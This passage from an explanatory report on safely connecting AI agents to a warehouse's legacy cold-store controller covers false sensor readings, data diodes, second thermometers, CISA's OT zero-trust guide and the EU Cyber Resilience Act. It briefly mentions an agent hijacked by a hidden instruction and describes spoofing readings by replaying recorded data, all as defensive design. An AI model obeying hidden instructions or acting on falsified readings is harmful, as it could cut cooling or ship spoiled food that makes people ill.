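A rule based on physics could then catch a sudden false drop in temperature, since the air in a full cold store cannot cool from 9 °C to 3 °C in ten seconds. But an intruder who starts before the compressor fails can keep reporting about 3 °C while the store warms, so the readings never jump. Replaying last week's temperatures would even reproduce the usual small variations, as Stuxnet's recording did.

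Monitoring works better against the steps that come before the false reading. Hardly anyone should be changing the controller's program, so a command to change it stands out. An intruder may have the best chance during maintenance, when such commands are normal and operators sometimes turn off alarms. NCSC therefore advises checking that maintenance work is legitimate. A network monitor also can't check the wire between the thermometer and the controller if that wire carries only an electrical signal.

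### One-way transfer

Many plants store their readings in a database called a historian. NCSC recommends copying it to a second historian in a buffer network between the plant and the office. Office systems, which would include the agent, then query the copy. A data diode can enforce this arrangement because its hardware lets data travel in only one direction.

A data diode lets data flow only out of the plant, so an agent hijacked by a hidden instruction cannot use that link to switch off the compressor. The diode does not protect the agent from false data, because it passes on a false reading of 3 °C just as it would a true reading of 9 °C. NCSC warns that a diode ensures only the direction of the data.

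The diode also makes some checks harder. A verifier outside the plant cannot send a fresh random number through it, so newer devices inside have to attest to a verifier on their own side, which can export its results. The agent's software also cannot request that a missing reading be resent, and it needs sequence numbers to detect that one is missing.

An agent that has to change something in the plant needs another route, such as an operator who reads its proposal and enters the change. NCSC advises against adding a second diode that points inward if ordinary software on the plant's side handles the untrusted data.

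During an attack, a company may cut every other connection and keep the diode open so that staff can still see what is happening. NCSC suggests extra checks at such times that the incoming values are within their expected ranges. These checks are a weak safeguard for an agent, because a false reading of 3 °C would pass if that is the temperature a cold store should report. The company should also stop the agent from shipping food based on those readings until someone has measured the temperature.

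### A second thermometer

The warehouse can buy a modern battery-powered thermometer with its own signing key and mobile connection. If the controller reports 3 °C and the new thermometer reports 9 °C, the agent holds the shipment and a worker checks the temperature with a handheld thermometer.

Adding a second sensor for every reading would be expensive, but few readings need one. Suppose the agent uses 200 readings, and errors in only four could make it ship spoiled food or throw away good food. Four extra thermometers would then guard against the most expensive mistakes. Errors in the other 196 readings might cause a needless inspection or a late repair, which the company can tolerate.

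The second thermometer doesn't control anything, so the warehouse can install it without changing the old controller. This helps where changes to the equipment would require a new safety certification. But two thermometers in one room rarely agree exactly, and one near the door will often read higher. Staff should compare both with a handheld thermometer before deciding how large a difference justifies holding a shipment.

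Sending both thermometers' readings through one gateway would save the cost of a mobile connection but lose most of the benefit of having two, as with redundant tank gauges. Even with separate connections, someone inside the cold store could put an ice pack on each thermometer.

### Zero trust in a plant

CISA published its guide to zero trust for operational technology (OT) on 29 April 2026 with the Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI. The guide is mainly for US government bodies, but any organization can use it. The agencies ask OT owners to assume that an intruder is already inside their network. Owners should list their equipment and connections, divide the network, control remote access, monitor traffic, and keep tested backups. Outsiders who need remote access should go through one hardened computer that requires more than a password, because the old devices behind it cannot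 identify users on their own.

The agencies write that applying office methods wholesale to OT is "neither reasonable nor feasible". The main differences are these:

| Task | Usual office practice | What the guide recommends for OT |
|---|---|---|
| Finding devices | Scan the network | Listen to traffic, and scan only with detailed knowledge of the equipment |
| Protecting messages | Encrypt them | Sign them first, and encrypt where secrecy matters |
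| Updating software | Install updates quickly | Wait for a maintenance window unless the risk is unusually high, and isolate the device meanwhile |
| Controlling access | Refuse anyone who fails a check | Keep an emergency way in, with close auditing |
| Containing an intruder | Disconnect the affected machine | Decide with the operators, because disconnection can itself be dangerous |

Signing is more useful than encryption against false readings, because the warehouse needs its temperature readings to be unaltered more than it needs them to be secret. The traffic monitor can also still read signed messages. CISA describes a gateway as the next best solution for devices that cannot sign.

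The guide also notes that an expired certificate need not stop operations if the messages are unencrypted. That makes sense for the compressor, which has to keep running. The agent can be stricter and treat a message sent under an expired certificate as doubtful, because holding a shipment for an hour does far less harm than shutting down the cooling.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union has begun to regulate the makers of connected devices. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU that connects, directly or indirectly, to another device or network, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. That definition is broad enough to include tills, scanners, trackers and industrial controllers.

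| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties apply, including security assessments for new products |

According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited flaw or severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident. From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to design products to be secure, sell them with secure settings, and maintain their security during the product's life, according to Matheson's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

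Most of this will not help the warehouse with its 2009 controller. Products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 are generally exempt from the Act unless someone substantially modifies them afterward, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. The reporting duty still applies to products of any age, even those the maker no longer supports. If the maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the controller, it must report the flaw, but the Act does not require it to repair products this old or search them for problems. If the maker has gone out of business, there may be nobody left to report the flaw.

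The Act's duties fall on manufacturers, importers and distributors (Heuking, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), so a warehouse that only uses the controller can keep it. If the warehouse buys a new gateway in 2028, the gateway will have to meet the Act's design rules, but the controller behind it still won't have to.

### Replace old devices first, or connect the agent?

The NCSC advises owners to treat obsolete products as untrusted, to regard separation as a temporary measure, and to set a timeline for replacement. The strongest reason for this advice is that a temporary gateway can easily become permanent. If the agent works and nobody sees a problem, the budget for new controllers may be spent elsewhere. Meanwhile, the company has to keep paying people who understand equipment that its maker no longer supports.

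Operators interviewed by CISA often compared the costs of secure protocols with those of separation and monitoring, and found the latter more predictable and easier to justify, according to Help Net Security. Richard Groome, an OT specialist at the security company e2e-assure, says in Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* that the debate wrongly assumes a simple upgrade can fix old sites. CISA still wants owners to replace insecure equipment gradually, as they buy new components, and to protect what remains in the meantime.

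A company that replaced all its old devices before using agents would wait years. If it has 300 controllers and each lasts 15 years, it replaces about 20 a year, so 200 old ones are still in use after five years. Few companies will wait 15 years to use agents in their plants, and many tasks don't require it. An agent that reads a compressor's running hours and suggests an inspection can work behind a gateway now, because a false reading leads at most to a wasted visit or a missed suggestion.

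However, the warehouse should not let an agent decide whether to ship food based on the 2009 controller alone, because a false temperature could make people ill. A second thermometer would probably help sooner than a new controller that supports attestation, and do more good, since attestation cannot detect an ice pack placed against the sensor.

When the company replaces controllers, it should start with those that supply data for the agent's most expensive decisions, even if other controllers are older. It should also check that the installer turns on the security features, since CISA finds that they are often disabled to make new equipment work with old.

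A controller that reaches the EU market in November 2027, a month before the Act's design rules apply, could run until 2042 without ever having to meet them. A buyer who can't wait can write the same requirements into the contract. The contract can also require that the controller's cryptographic methods be replaceable, because those used in 2027 may not stay secure for 15 years.
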